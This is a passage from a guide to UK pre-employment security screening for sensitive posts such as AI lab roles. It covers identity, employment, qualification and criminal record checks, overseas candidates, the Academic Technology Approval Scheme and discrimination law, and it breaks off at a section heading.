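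In *DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale* (2025), Google's threat intelligence team reported that North Korean IT workers were increasingly active in Europe. One worker had used at least 12 personas in Europe and the United States in late 2024 and had sought jobs with defence and government organisations. He gave false references and used some of his personas to vouch for others. The team also linked these workers to projects in the UK, including web development and AI applications, and found that a company laptop meant for use in New York was running in London.

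These cases do not show how common the practice is, because Google could count only the workers it had identified. In a September 2024 advisory, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the Treasury, judged it "almost certain" that North Korean IT workers were targeting UK firms by posing as freelancers from third countries. It warned that paying them could breach financial sanctions, so a deceived employer may face legal trouble as well as a security breach.

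Posing as a freelancer abroad also avoids the right-to-work check, which applies only to work done in the UK. A company that hires a programmer who claims to live in Poland does not have to check his status under the scheme, and the 2026 extension does not change that. Unless the company chooses to verify his identity, it may never see an original document.

In January 2025 the FBI warned that North Korean workers had copied company code and demanded money after employers discovered them. It advised companies to verify identity during interviews, at the start of employment and throughout it, and to recruit and onboard staff in person as much as possible. For a remote post with access to sensitive systems, the employer could require the recruit to collect the laptop in person from a member of staff who can compare them with their passport details and interview photograph. This would be harder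 for a helper to get around than a delivery, because the helper would have to pass as the recruit.

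## Checking employment history, qualifications and criminal records

Once an employer has confirmed an applicant's identity, it can check the applicant's claims about their past. Most of the evidence has to come from other organisations, chiefly former employers, universities and the agencies that issue criminal record certificates. These organisations often limit what they disclose, either out of caution or because the law restricts them.

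### Three years of work

BPSS requires three years of employment history, counted back from the date of the checks. For ordinary jobs, the UK Government accepts either references from employers or records from PAYE, the system through which employers deduct income tax from wages and pay it to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). The candidate can supply the PAYE record as a PDF.

With a tax record, the hiring employer doesn't have to wait for a former employer to reply, and the entries come from employers. However, a candidate could edit a PDF before sending it, so for a sensitive post the hiring employer could ask the candidate to open the record on HMRC's website during a meeting. Even a genuine tax record doesn't show what someone did in a job or why they left.

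Self-employed candidates have no employer to confirm their dates, so the hiring employer must establish when they worked for themselves and what happened to the business, using evidence from HMRC, a bank, an accountant, a solicitor or clients. NPSA also suggests checking Companies House, the official register of companies. An entry there shows that a freelance programmer registered a company, but not that it had any customers, so a client who can describe the work is better evidence. If the candidate was in full-time education, the reference should come from the university or college.

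The six-month threshold applies to the total of all gaps in the three years, so an employer should ask for evidence from someone who was out of work for four months in 2024 and three months in 2026. Employers can also look into shorter gaps if the post justifies it.

NPSA would ideally like the period checked to include at least two jobs with different employers. If a candidate has spent eight years at one company, a three-year check relies entirely on that company.

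### What references contain

NPSA lists dates, position, duties, salary, reason for leaving and any gaps as things to confirm, but most references now give only the dates and job title. NPSA attributes this mainly to the risk of being sued over what a reference says. Many employers let only the human resources department write references and tend to avoid giving one at all if it might start a dispute.

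According to NPSA, a reference should be accurate and fair, contain facts, not opinions, and not conceal anything relevant to the new job. But a human resources officer can avoid most arguments by confirming only the candidate's employment dates and job title. An engineer whose last employer suspected her of copying files may get the same short reference as a colleague who left on good terms. A short reference shouldn't count against a candidate, but it provides no evidence in their favour beyond the dates.

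An employer can sometimes learn more by asking specific questions. NPSA recommends putting them in a standard form, which also tends to bring quicker replies. The employer can ask for a line manager's reference, if company policy allows, and ask the candidate at interview why they left each job. If the answers conflict, NPSA advises raising this sensitively, because there may be an innocent explanation.

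Employers should not normally contact the candidate's current employer without permission. A candidate may refuse until they have an offer, so the most recent job may be the last one checked. Under BPSS, employers should warn candidates that supplying contact details for other referees counts as consent to use them.

The government has a partial remedy for its own recruitment in the Internal Fraud Hub, which holds the details of civil servants whom participating organisations dismissed for fraud, or would have dismissed had they not resigned. These organisations must check new appointments within the scheme against the Hub, and the people listed are banned from civil service jobs in these organisations for five years. Because the scheme is for government bodies, a private employer has to rely on the reference.

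### Confirming that a referee is real

A false reference can come from an invented company, or from a friend who claims to work at a real one. The employer should therefore:

1. Confirm that the company exists, for example in a business directory.
2. Find its telephone number or email address independently.
3. Ask the company whether it employs the referee and whether the referee wrote the reference.
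4. Discuss the contents with the referee and keep a note of the conversation.

The third step matters most when the company is genuine. An impostor can easily set up an email address that resembles a real company's, but will find it harder to intercept a call to the switchboard. This procedure would have made it harder for the North Korean worker to use some of his personas to vouch for others, unless he had also invented the companies.

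NPSA advises employers to take extra care with written references that the applicant supplies, particularly if they contain basic spelling mistakes. A forged reference can be free of such mistakes, so the employer still needs to contact the referee.

### Qualifications

BPSS requires employers to verify academic history and qualifications where they apply to the candidate. NPSA suggests deciding for each post whether the check is proportionate. It also suggests confirming professional qualifications no matter how old they are, since an engineer who claims to have qualified 20 years ago may never have qualified.

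The employer should see the original certificate and compare the name, dates, course title and grade with the application form. It should then ask the institution that issued the certificate to confirm the same details. The institution may ask for the applicant's signed consent.

Employers can check British degrees through Higher Education Degree Datacheck (HEDD), a paid online service that can verify where someone studied, the dates, the award and the grade. It also holds details of known bogus institutions.

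UK ENIC, the national agency for recognising international qualifications, helps employers compare foreign qualifications with British ones. It might say that a foreign degree is comparable to a British master's, but the employer would still need to ask the university whether the applicant holds the degree.

Degree mills sell bogus or substandard degrees, mostly online, for little or no work. Some back them up with accreditation mills, sham agencies that "accredit" institutions for a fee. If an employer doesn't have time to contact every university, NPSA suggests at least comparing the certificate with the form and searching online to confirm that the institution exists. These checks are weak protection against a degree mill, which may have a presentable website. The employer should also check that the institution has the authority to award degrees and that its country's authorities recognise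 its accreditor.

### Spent and unspent convictions

The Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 lets people with old convictions apply for most jobs without mentioning them. The length of the rehabilitation period depends on the sentence and the offender's age, and not directly on the offence. The government's *Rehabilitation Periods* gives the current rules for England and Wales. The main periods for adults are:

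| Sentence | When the conviction becomes spent |
|---|---|
| Simple caution | Immediately |
| Conditional caution | After 3 months, or earlier if the caution ends |
| Fine | 12 months after conviction |
| Community order | When the order ends, or 2 years after conviction if it has no end date |
| Driving endorsement | 5 years after conviction |
| Prison, 1 year or less | 12 months after the sentence ends |
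| Prison, more than 1 year and up to 4 | 4 years after the sentence ends |
| Prison, more than 4 years | 7 years after the sentence ends, with exceptions |
| Life imprisonment | Never |

A prison sentence includes any time on licence after release. A suspended sentence counts as a prison sentence of the length the court imposed. The exceptions to the seven-year rule are mainly serious violent, sexual and terrorist offences, which never become spent if they led to a sentence of more than four years.

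These periods took effect on 28 October 2023, but NPSA's April 2023 guide still gives the old rule that sentences of more than four years never become spent. An employer following the guide could unlawfully reject someone whose five-year sentence for fraud ended more than seven years ago.

If someone is convicted again before their first conviction is spent, both convictions usually remain unspent until the later of the two dates on which they would have become spent separately.

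The rules on spent convictions can produce odd results for security screening. In one of the government's examples, Ranjit receives three months in prison for fraud in May 2015, and the conviction becomes spent in August 2016. A finance department that checked him that September would not have seen the conviction, but a driving endorsement from the same day would have stayed unspent until 2020. The Act exists to help people back into work, so its rehabilitation periods were not meant to measure how far an employer can trust someone with money or secrets.

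The Act also complicates the check on gaps. Suppose a candidate received a one-year sentence in January 2024 and spent six months of it in prison. The sentence ended in January 2025, and the conviction became spent a year later. An employer checking three years of history in October 2026 would find the gap, but the candidate would not have to reveal the conviction to explain it. According to the government's *Guidance on the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 and the Exceptions Order 1975*, an employer acts unlawfully if it takes into account a conviction it was not entitled to ask about.

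### Levels of disclosure

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) issues criminal record certificates for England and Wales. Disclosure Scotland and AccessNI do the same for Scotland and Northern Ireland, where the rehabilitation periods differ. DBS offers several levels of check. Employers can also ask applicants about their criminal record.

| Level | What it covers | Which posts |
|---|---|---|
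| Self-declaration | Unspent convictions the applicant admits to | Any |
| Basic | Unspent convictions and conditional cautions | Any |
| Standard | Also spent convictions and adult cautions, except those the law filters out | Posts on a legal list of exceptions |
| Enhanced | Also relevant information held by local police | Certain posts, mostly with children or vulnerable adults |
| Enhanced with barred lists | Also whether the person is barred from such work | A narrower group of posts |

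A self-declaration costs nothing, but it is most useful alongside a Basic check, because the employer can compare the two. An applicant may omit a conviction because they wrongly believe it is spent. The government has an online tool for checking whether a conviction is spent.

Anyone aged 16 or over can apply for a Basic check, and an employer can apply on their behalf with their consent. The fee is £21.50, according to *Criminal record checks DBS explained* by Unlock, a charity that supports people with criminal records. People who apply directly can share the result online through DBS, but only if it contains no convictions. The employer would therefore need to see the certificate if the applicant has an unspent conviction. Under BPSS, the employer must also check that the certificate matches the applicant's identity documents.

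Standard and Enhanced checks are only for posts that the law names. The recruiting organisation has to work out whether a post is eligible, and DBS warns that organisations break the law if they apply for a level the post does not qualify for. NPSA warns that employers also face a fine if they try to get around the rules by making applicants request their own police records.

### Whether an AI lab post qualifies

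An ordinary research or engineering post at an AI lab qualifies only for a Basic check. Posts eligible for a Standard check include court staff, prison staff, some senior financial roles and people who care for vulnerable adults (DBS, 2026). Solicitors and chartered accountants are eligible when they enter the profession, but not each time they change jobs. *The Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 (Exceptions) Order 1975*, which contains the underlying list, has no entry for software, scientific research or access to valuable data.

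Because private security licences are on the list, a guard who needs one to work at the lab's front door may have to disclose spent convictions to get it, but an engineer who can copy the model weights does not have to disclose theirs to the lab.

One of the rules that DBS (2026) reproduces allows Enhanced checks for "any office or employment which relates to national security", which could arguably describe a lab post protecting model weights from a foreign state. The post must also satisfy the Exceptions Order, whose national security provision covers only questions asked by, or on behalf of, people working for the Crown, the UK Atomic Energy Authority or two financial regulators.

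UK Security Vetting can therefore ask a lab employee about spent convictions if the employee needs a clearance for government work, but the lab's recruiters cannot ask about them for the lab's own purposes. The words "on behalf of" might cover a lab acting for a government department, but they would not cover a lab that only considers its own secrets important to the country.

The law is less clear when a lab learns of a spent conviction by accident. Normally, the lab could not reject a candidate because of the conviction. *The Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 (Exceptions) Order 1975 (Amendment)* (2013) lifted this protection for "any action taken for the purpose of safeguarding national security", without specifying who must take the action. A lab that came across a spent conviction for stealing a former employer's data could try to rely on this wording, but it should take legal advice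 first because the provision may not cover a private employer's decision.

### Weighing a conviction

If a candidate has an unspent conviction, BPSS requires the employer to prepare a risk assessment and consider:

- whether the offence casts doubt on the reputation of the person or the organisation
- whether it would affect the person's ability to do the job
- whether it is relevant to the post, as fraud could be for a finance role
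- how long ago it happened
- its background and nature
- how serious it was
- whether there is a pattern of offences

The government's guidance on the 1974 Act adds the person's age at the time of the offence and what else the employer knows about their conduct before and since. Employers would do well to consider both, because a 35-year-old with an unspent conviction from last year is a different case from someone who served a long sentence for an offence at 19 and has worked steadily since release.

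A recent conviction for breaking into a former employer's network would be a serious concern in a candidate for systems administrator at an AI lab. A drink-driving conviction would matter much less, unless the candidate had hidden it. BPSS lists undeclared convictions as a reason for concern in their own right, alongside false claims on a CV, unexplained gaps, unresponsive references and evasiveness. Minor problems can add up. A late reference means little on its own, but it matters more if the candidate also avoids questions about why they left that job.

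BPSS recommends that employers give candidates an early chance to explain any conviction or discrepancy and provide evidence. Candidates have no strict right to this, but skipping it would be unwise because a criminal record certificate could belong to someone with a similar name, or a former employer could have recorded the wrong dates. If the employer hires the candidate, it should use the risk assessment to guide any later security questions about them.

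### How often the checks find something

The best recent figures come from DBS and cover only convictions. People requested an average of 2.6 million Basic checks a year between 2019 and 2024, and about 36,000 a year, or roughly one in 70, revealed a conviction. Many of these applicants may have already declared the conviction, so the figure doesn't measure dishonesty. It also covers every kind of job, and the rate among applicants for research posts could be quite different.

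Reliable figures on false employment histories and degrees are harder to find. NPSA says the UK has more than 330 accreditation mills, but its source is a 2011 report by Verifile, a company that sells background checks. Even if the number were current, it would not show how many applicants use a bogus degree or how many employers notice.

### Limits of a clean record

A Basic certificate leaves out spent convictions, arrests, current investigations and allegations. It would also miss most spying and theft of trade secrets, because these appear only if someone notices the offence, identifies the culprit and reports it to the police, and the case leads to a conviction that is still unspent. A company that discovers a departing researcher has taken its code may prefer to recover the files and settle quietly. If it later confirms only her job title and dates of employment, the reference will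 be accurate, but neither it nor the certificate will tell her next employer about the theft.

A foreign intelligence service choosing someone to place in a company would probably avoid a person with a criminal record. An employee it first approaches after several years in the job will usually have had nothing to hide when hired. Criminal record checks can also miss convictions abroad because DBS has no access to foreign records, so the employer needs a police certificate from the country concerned.

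The certificate also shows a person's criminal record only as it stood on the day DBS issued it. It has no official expiry date, and BPSS lets employers accept one more than 90 days old if they are comfortable with the risk. Employers can check for changes to Standard and Enhanced certificates through the DBS Update Service, though DBS cautions that this is not continuous monitoring. The service does not cover Basic checks, so a lab that wants to recheck an engineer after three years will need a new Basic certificate.

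## Screening candidates who have lived abroad

Employers run the same checks on people who have lived abroad, but most of the evidence is in another country. A DBS certificate will not show a conviction in Canada, and someone who has never worked in Britain has no PAYE record. Employers have to ask foreign universities, companies and police forces for evidence, and decide what to do if it never arrives.

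These checks depend on where someone has lived, not on nationality. A British citizen returning from three years in Shanghai needs the same documents as a Chinese citizen arriving from there. The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), a separate government check on some foreign researchers, does depend on nationality.

### The six-month rule

Under BPSS, an employer needs extra evidence about anyone who has lived overseas for six months or more in the last three years. The UK Government requires it to ask for original documents of at least one of these kinds:

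- proof of residence abroad
- references from foreign employers or universities
- references from British bodies overseas, such as embassies or the British Council
- police certificates from the countries of residence, if they are available and the employer can verify them

Where appropriate, the employer should also confirm dates from passports and work permits by contacting embassies or consulates. It should think carefully before doing this for someone who has fled their own government, because that government would learn from the enquiry where they are applying to work.

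A candidate could satisfy the overseas residence rule with a tenancy agreement, which shows where she lived but not what she did there. BPSS still requires the employer to verify three years of work or study. If a UK criminal record check provides too little evidence because the candidate lived abroad, the employer must also obtain an overseas police check. A police certificate is therefore effectively compulsory for a recent arrival, even though it looks optional in the list above.

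Some candidates cannot get a UK certificate because they have not lived in the country. The employer must then find another form of assurance that fits its appetite for risk.

The three-year window limits how much the employer learns. If checks begin on 1 January 2027, a person who moved to Britain in mid-2023 after 30 years abroad needs no overseas documents. The UK Government doesn't specify whether separate stays abroad are added together, as gaps in employment are. A cautious employer would add them, so that two stays of four months each trigger the rule.

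A lack of UK residence does not automatically rule anyone out, although some roles require candidates to have lived in the UK for a certain period. Civil servants must meet separate nationality rules, which do not apply to contractors or suppliers' staff.

### Collecting evidence from abroad

NPSA warns that applicants may exaggerate a foreign job because they expect nobody to check it, or leave out a period abroad to hide something such as a criminal record. It suggests asking for:

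- an itinerary
- a document from a landlord
- bank or credit card statements
- references from foreign employers or universities
- character references that give dates and places of meeting

The employer should tell applicants that it will verify references independently. It can compare the stated dates with passport stamps, but a missing stamp may mean nothing, since travellers cross many European borders without getting one. NPSA advises asking for other evidence in such cases.

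Some countries have better employment records than Britain. In many European countries, employers give departing staff an official written reference. Many of these countries also issue labour books, which record a person's entire working life, including changes of role. Where labour books exist, an employer may not write a separate reference, so the British employer should ask to see the book.

In some countries, records may be on paper or in a regional office, or the law may restrict who can see them. Universities close between terms, and documents need translating. According to NPSA, these obstacles lead some employers to take a "best you can approach" to candidates from overseas. This can mean a lower standard for the people the employer knows least about. For example, an employer that insists on confirming a degree from Leeds might accept a scanned certificate from an overseas university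 it does not know.

An employer can pay a screening company to do the work. A good one has staff who speak the language, work in the right time zone and know which government records are reliable. NPSA recommends asking how the company operates in countries where it has no office. If it uses a local company, the employer should find out which one.

### Foreign police certificates

NPSA publishes a guide to obtaining criminal record checks in 63 countries. For each country it gives the cost, the likely waiting time, where to apply, and the type and language of the certificate. The government's website covers other countries, and an embassy may help with any that remain.

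In many countries, only the applicant can request a certificate. The employer therefore receives it from the person it is checking, who could have altered it. As with a degree certificate, the safest course is to confirm it with the issuing authority.

A foreign certificate is not necessarily equivalent to one from the DBS. Some are certificates of conviction, and others are certificates of conduct. Countries also classify offences differently, and some delete convictions automatically after a period that may depend on the length of the sentence. A clean certificate could therefore omit a conviction that would still be unspent in Britain. Another certificate might show an old conviction that would be spent here, or one for something that is not a crime here, such as joining a banned political party. An employer should take legal advice before rejecting someone for either reason.

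The employer should find out which period and offences each certificate covers, and whether the records are national or regional. Otherwise it might mistake a certificate from one province for one that covers the whole country.

Police certificates also provide almost no evidence about whether a candidate works for the foreign government whose police issued them. A government that wanted to place a spy in a British company could make sure that its own police issued a clean certificate. The certificates are still useful evidence about ordinary crime.

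### When the checks cannot be completed

NPSA describes three courses of action for an employer that cannot complete the checks on a candidate from overseas:

- **Managed access while checks continue.** After the identity and right-to-work checks, the employer gives the person temporary, managed access to the site while it carries out fuller checks in the country where they last lived. Full employment depends on the results.
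- **Declining the candidate.** The employer does not hire the person because it cannot do the checks or get enough assurance in other ways. This should not reflect on their honesty.
- **Hiring with other safeguards.** The employer accepts that some information will not arrive and uses security measures that match the risk of giving access without it.

Managed access is suitable when evidence is delayed. If a Canadian police certificate is due in six weeks, the employer loses little by keeping the recruit away from sensitive material until it arrives. When the evidence will never be available, for instance because a war has destroyed a university's records, the employer can hire the person with other safeguards. These should last as long as the risk does, which may be the person's whole time in the post.

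NPSA suggests escorts and restricted zones for unscreened contractors, but these control only physical access. For a programmer, the employer would also need to limit which files and systems the person's account can open.

NPSA sets no time limit on managed access. If a foreign university never replies, the manager may get tired of the restrictions and lift them without learning anything new about the candidate. An employer could prevent this by setting a fixed end date, as BS 7858 does for conditional starts.

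When an employer declines a candidate, its records should distinguish between information it could not verify and information it found to be false. The same person may apply again later with better documents, and a vague note about "failed screening" would unfairly count against them. Employers should also be wary of automatically declining candidates whose information they cannot verify, because this would mainly exclude people from countries with poor record-keeping and could breach discrimination law.

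### The Academic Technology Approval Scheme

For some university research, the government itself assesses the person. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) runs the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) and decides each application. FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* explains the rules. The scheme originally covered students. According to Imperial College London's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, the government extended it on 21 May 2021 to researchers working at PhD level or above.

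ATAS is meant to stop people from acquiring knowledge in Britain that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, the means of delivering them, or advanced conventional military technology. The government does not present it as a check for commercial espionage or general dishonesty, so a researcher who planned to sell a university's drug formula to a competitor might raise no concern under ATAS.

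An ATAS certificate applies only to a particular course or research project and gives no access to classified information, so it is not a national security vetting (NSV) clearance. The Foreign Office minister Seema Malhotra did call ATAS "a national security vetting process, not a routine administrative check" in a Commons debate in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

### Who needs a certificate

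Nationals of 38 countries do not need a certificate: the European Union members, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Nationals of other countries, including friendly ones such as India and Israel, need one if their subject and visa require it, unless they have indefinite leave to remain in the UK.

A dual national is exempt if they hold a valid passport from a country on the list and their UK visa is linked to that passport. Residence makes no difference, so a Chinese citizen who has worked in Toronto for ten years still needs a certificate, and a Canadian who took a doctorate at a Chinese military university is exempt.

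The subject rules use standard codes. The university tells applicants the code for their course or research area and, for staff, whether their occupation code requires a certificate. Loughborough University's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* lists codes for subjects including electronic engineering, chemical engineering, naval architecture, materials technology, and polymers and textiles. The range is broad because many civilian technologies also have military uses.

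The type of visa determines when someone needs the certificate, and sometimes whether they need one at all.

| When a certificate is needed | Visa |
|---|---|
| Before applying for the visa | Student, Skilled Worker, Intra Company Transfer, Global Business Mobility, Scale-up, and two Temporary Work routes |
| Before starting study or research, but not for the visa application | High Potential Individual |
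| Before starting research, but not for the visa application | Standard Visitor, for visiting academics |
| Before starting study only | Global Talent, Graduate, Innovator Founder, Start-up, UK Ancestry, British National Overseas, and dependants of people with work or study visas |

If a visa does not require a certificate at the application stage, the university or research institution has to check for one before the person starts. Immigration officials may not have noticed earlier that the certificate was missing.

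### What the Foreign Office examines

Applying is free. Applicants describe their studies and jobs, explain any gaps in employment, list their publications and say who is funding them. They also name two referees, ideally people they have known for more than three years. One should come from their home country and the other should be an academic. Researchers add a statement of the project agreed with the institution, the name of the project lead or line manager, and a personal statement explaining why they want to do the work and what they hope to do later.

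An ATAS applicant has to disclose funding and publications, including any foreign scholarship or paper written with a weapons laboratory. These would not appear in a BPSS file.

Officials compare the answers with academic and official records and with any earlier ATAS applications. FCDO treats unexplained inconsistencies and information it cannot confirm as false, and refuses the application. This is much harsher than NPSA's approach for employers, which allows them to hire someone whose history they cannot fully verify. Applicants may use AI tools to make their answers clearer, but not to invent any part of them.

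The applicant and the institution both receive the outcome. FCDO does not promise to give reasons, so a university may not find out why it cannot employ someone. A refused applicant can appeal by email. They must wait 90 days before reapplying for the same subject at the same institution, but can apply for a different course or institution in the meantime.

A certificate can be used to apply for a visa for six months. After that, it remains valid for the length of the course or research, as long as the visa lasts. Researchers need a new one if they change institution or job title, or if the content or scope of their project changes.

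### Private employers, AI research and the Global Talent visa

According to the FCDO, ATAS applies only to employers that also hold a student sponsor licence, which universities and colleges need to bring in international students. A private company would not normally have one, so it can hire a Chinese or Indian researcher on a Skilled Worker visa without an ATAS certificate, even if the same person would need one to do the same research at a university.

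This saves the company time, but it cannot see the government's assessment or use the scheme to request one for its own recruits. An old ATAS certificate from a candidate's British doctorate shows that the Foreign Office approved that project at that university, but it is of little use in assessing the candidate for a different job several years later.

Whether ATAS covers AI research at universities depends on the subject and occupation codes. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP who called the January debate, included AI among research subjects that could require approval (Hansard, 2026). Some AI projects might also come under an engineering code, for example if they involve designing chips. A university recruiting an AI researcher should confirm the codes before it promises a start date.

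The Global Talent visa creates another exception. FCDO gives the example of a contracted researcher on this visa, who does not need an ATAS certificate for the job. A visa holder who later enrols on a sensitive course does need one. The Graduate visa also requires a certificate only for study, so someone who finishes a British degree and stays on as a researcher may not face a new check until they change visa.

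Export control law still applies to private companies covered by the exception, and it covers knowledge as well as goods. The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that the controls on weapons of mass destruction extend to transfers of software or technology within the UK for use in such weapons. A company could therefore need a licence to share certain technology with its own employee in London, if it knew or suspected that he intended to use it for such a weapon. The company has to notice such an intention itself, whereas under ATAS officials look into the person before the work begins.

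### Applications, delays and missing refusal figures

Ministers regularly publish the number of applications. A written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025) lists 33,945 applications between 1 January and 13 November 2025, of which 670 (about one in 50) took longer than 30 working days. In the January debate, Malhotra put the total for 2025 at about 35,000, compared with about 17,000 in 2017.

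Applications peaked earlier, although her comparison suggests steady growth. By 23 November 2022, the Foreign Office had received more than 45,000 applications that year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2022). The oldest outstanding application had been waiting 324 days.

Figures for refusals are much harder to find, and none of these answers gives one. When an MP asked in 2023 how many Chinese applicants the Foreign Office had rejected, the minister replied in UK Parliament's *China* (2023) that the scheme is "country-agnostic" and that the government therefore does not publish decisions by country. This explanation is weak because the scheme exempts 38 nationalities. In another answer on Chinese applicants, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, the government cited national security instead.

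National security is the stronger argument for withholding a breakdown, which could help a foreign government work out which applicants get through. The Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom of information disputes, accepted this argument in ICO's *Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2011), after the department refused to release a breakdown of rejected student applications. A tribunal dismissed the appeal.

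The 2023 answer refers readers to the annual reports on strategic export controls for data on the whole scheme. The word "refusal" could be misread there. The 508 refusals in the UK Government's licensing statistics for 2025 are of licences to export or trade in goods and technology, not of ATAS applicants.

The published figures show how quickly the Foreign Office handles ATAS applications but not how many it refuses, so it is difficult to judge how well it chooses whom to clear. A low refusal rate might mean that ATAS deters the people it is meant to stop, that few such people apply, or that officials miss them.

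Chamberlain complained mainly about delays. She said some applicants to the University of St Andrews had waited up to six months, and that the Russell Group of research universities reported similar cases. Some researchers had gone to other countries instead, and some large companies had withdrawn from university projects. Another MP, Jim Shannon, said delays had left funded posts in Northern Ireland unfilled.

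A delay in the ATAS checks can also hold up a student's visa application. According to Hansard's *Written Corrections* (2026), St Andrews does not issue a confirmation of acceptance until the checks are complete, and the student cannot apply for a visa before then.

These accounts are compatible with the government's figure that 98% of applications are decided on time. The other 2% amounts to hundreds of people a year, and probably includes a high proportion of complicated cases. A decision can also be on time and still come too late for the start of term. Chamberlain said that a tenth of ATAS students at St Andrews had their start dates affected, which is five times the national rate of late decisions.

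Chamberlain's other complaint, also covered in Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026), was that nobody could find out what was happening to an application. A Syrian academic at St Andrews was renewing his visa when his father died. He missed the funeral because leaving the country would have meant starting both applications again. Chamberlain's office found only one email address for ATAS enquiries, and when she rang the Foreign Office helpline, the person who answered did not know what ATAS was.

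Malhotra replied that the team had expedited the case once it heard about it and finished within about 14 days. Chamberlain said she had not known this until the debate, and Malhotra accepted that she should have received clearer information. Malhotra said work was under way to sort applications faster, add staff for complex cases and improve IT, but that some security checks are outside the control of both the Foreign Office and the Home Office.

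Chamberlain had also asked whether a target of 40 or 50 days would be more honest, and whether the government would put it into a formal agreement with universities. Six days after the debate, a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2026) repeated the 98% figure and concluded that no new service standard was needed. The November 2025 answer had been similarly unhelpful, because the minister was asked how long the slowest application in the past year had taken and did not say.

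Universities should plan around the guidance for applicants, not the 98% figure. FCDO tells applicants to expect at least 30 working days, with longer waits possible between April and August, and offers no fast track.

### A worked example

Suppose a research company in London makes a provisional offer to Lin, a Chinese citizen who has never lived in the UK. Her checks begin on 1 January 2027, so the three-year window starts on 1 January 2024. She did her doctorate in China, travelled for two and a half months, worked in Toronto for just over a year and then spent two months at her parents' home in China.

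| Period | Length | Activity | Evidence under BPSS | Evidence under BS 7858 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 to 30 June 2025 | 18 months | Doctorate in China | Confirmation from the university | Confirmation from the university |
| 1 July to 15 September 2025 | 2.5 months (77 days) | Travel | None required for the gap | Proof of what she was doing |
| 16 September 2025 to 31 October 2026 | 13.5 months | Job in Toronto | Confirmation from the employer | Confirmation from the employer |
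| 1 November to 31 December 2026 | 2 months (61 days) | At home in China | None required for the gap | Proof of what she was doing |

Under BPSS, the company verifies her identity and her right to work, then confirms the doctorate and the job. She has no British tax record, so the company needs a letter from the university and a reference from Toronto. These also satisfy the rule on overseas residence, which applies because she spent the whole period being checked abroad.

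Her two gaps total 4.5 months, which is below the six-month threshold, so the company can ask about them but does not have to seek evidence. If she had travelled for another six weeks before starting in Toronto, the total would have reached six months and the company would have had to seek evidence.

A UK criminal record certificate would not cover any period when she lived in the UK, so even a clean one would be almost useless as evidence. The company therefore has to obtain police certificates from China and Canada, where she lived. It would have no obvious reason to request them from countries she only travelled through.

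BS 7858 is stricter about the gaps, because each is longer than 31 days. Lin could account for her travels with bookings, passport stamps and card payments, and for the two months at home with bank statements or a letter from someone who saw her regularly. If she had no such records, she could cover both gaps with a statutory declaration, so the company could be relying on her word for all 4.5 months.

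BS 7858 also requires at least five years of history, back to 1 January 2022. If Lin began her doctorate in September 2021, the same university can confirm the extra two years. She could start work conditionally once the company had verified the most recent three years, including both gaps. It would then have 12 weeks to finish the screening. The standard's search for court judgments and insolvency would probably find nothing, because she has had no chance to run up debts in Britain.

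Suppose that everything arrives and is in order. The company knows that she earned the degree, held the job and has no convictions on either police certificate. It may still not know:

- who paid for her doctorate, and on what conditions
- who else worked on her research, and who used the results
- why she left Toronto after little more than a year
- what she did during the gaps, if it followed only BPSS
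- whether either country had deleted an old conviction

None of this is evidence against her. An employer applying BPSS would disregard the same gaps in a British candidate's history, and most people who leave a job after a year have ordinary reasons. The company can ask her about all five matters at interview, but some of her answers will be hard to confirm.

Lin might also have needed ATAS approval if a university had offered her the same work. On a Skilled Worker visa, she would have needed a certificate before applying for the visa if her subject and occupation codes required one. In that case, the Foreign Office would have asked about her funding, publications and plans. On a Global Talent visa, she would not have needed a certificate for the job. At the private company, she doesn't need one on either visa, so the government doesn't make that assessment.

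Suppose the Canadian certificate and both references have arrived by her start date, but the Chinese certificate has not. The company could let her begin on work that uses only published research, with an account that cannot open anything confidential, and set a review date. If a clean certificate arrives before then, she gets normal access. If no certificate ever arrives, the company must choose between keeping some of the restrictions, which may make the job pointless for both of them, and ending her employment, recording only that it could not complete the check.

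## What discrimination and data protection law allow

The London company in the last example asked Lin for a Chinese police certificate because she had lived in China. If it had asked for the same certificate only because she is a Chinese citizen, it would probably have broken discrimination law. Under that law, a lot depends on why the employer makes a check. Data protection law is more about whether the employer needs the information and what it does with it.

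### Nationality and national origin

The Equality Act 2010 applies in England, Wales and Scotland and protects job applicants, employees and contract workers. Under the official notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, race includes colour, nationality (including citizenship), and ethnic or national origins. National origins can differ from citizenship. Queen Mary University of London's *definition of race equality act 2010* gives the example of someone with Chinese national origins who lives in Britain on a British passport. If an employer changed a rule about "Chinese citizens" to one about "people with a Chinese background", the rule would therefore still be based on race, and it would also apply to some British citizens.

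Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race. A good motive is no defence. Employers can justify it as proportionate only when the characteristic is age, so direct race discrimination is lawful only if a specific exception applies.

Indirect discrimination happens when an employer's rule applies to everyone but puts people of a particular nationality or origin at a disadvantage. The rule is lawful if the employer can show it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Nearly all tribunals would accept that security is a legitimate aim. The harder questions are whether the rule improves security and whether a milder measure would work as well.

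Four exceptions could matter to an employer that screens for security:

- **Crown employment.** Schedule 22 to the *Equality Act 2010* lets the Crown and certain public bodies restrict jobs by birth, nationality, descent or residence. The civil service nationality rules depend on this, but a private company can't use it.
- **Government requirements.** Schedule 23 to the *Equality Act 2010* protects nationality discrimination and residence rules if legislation or a minister requires them, or a minister has approved the arrangements. It does not mention colour or ethnic origin.
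- **Occupational requirements.** Schedule 9 allows an employer to require a particular characteristic if the work calls for it and the requirement is proportionate.
- **National security.** Section 192 is the broadest of the four and the one a private lab is most likely to consider.

### The national security exception

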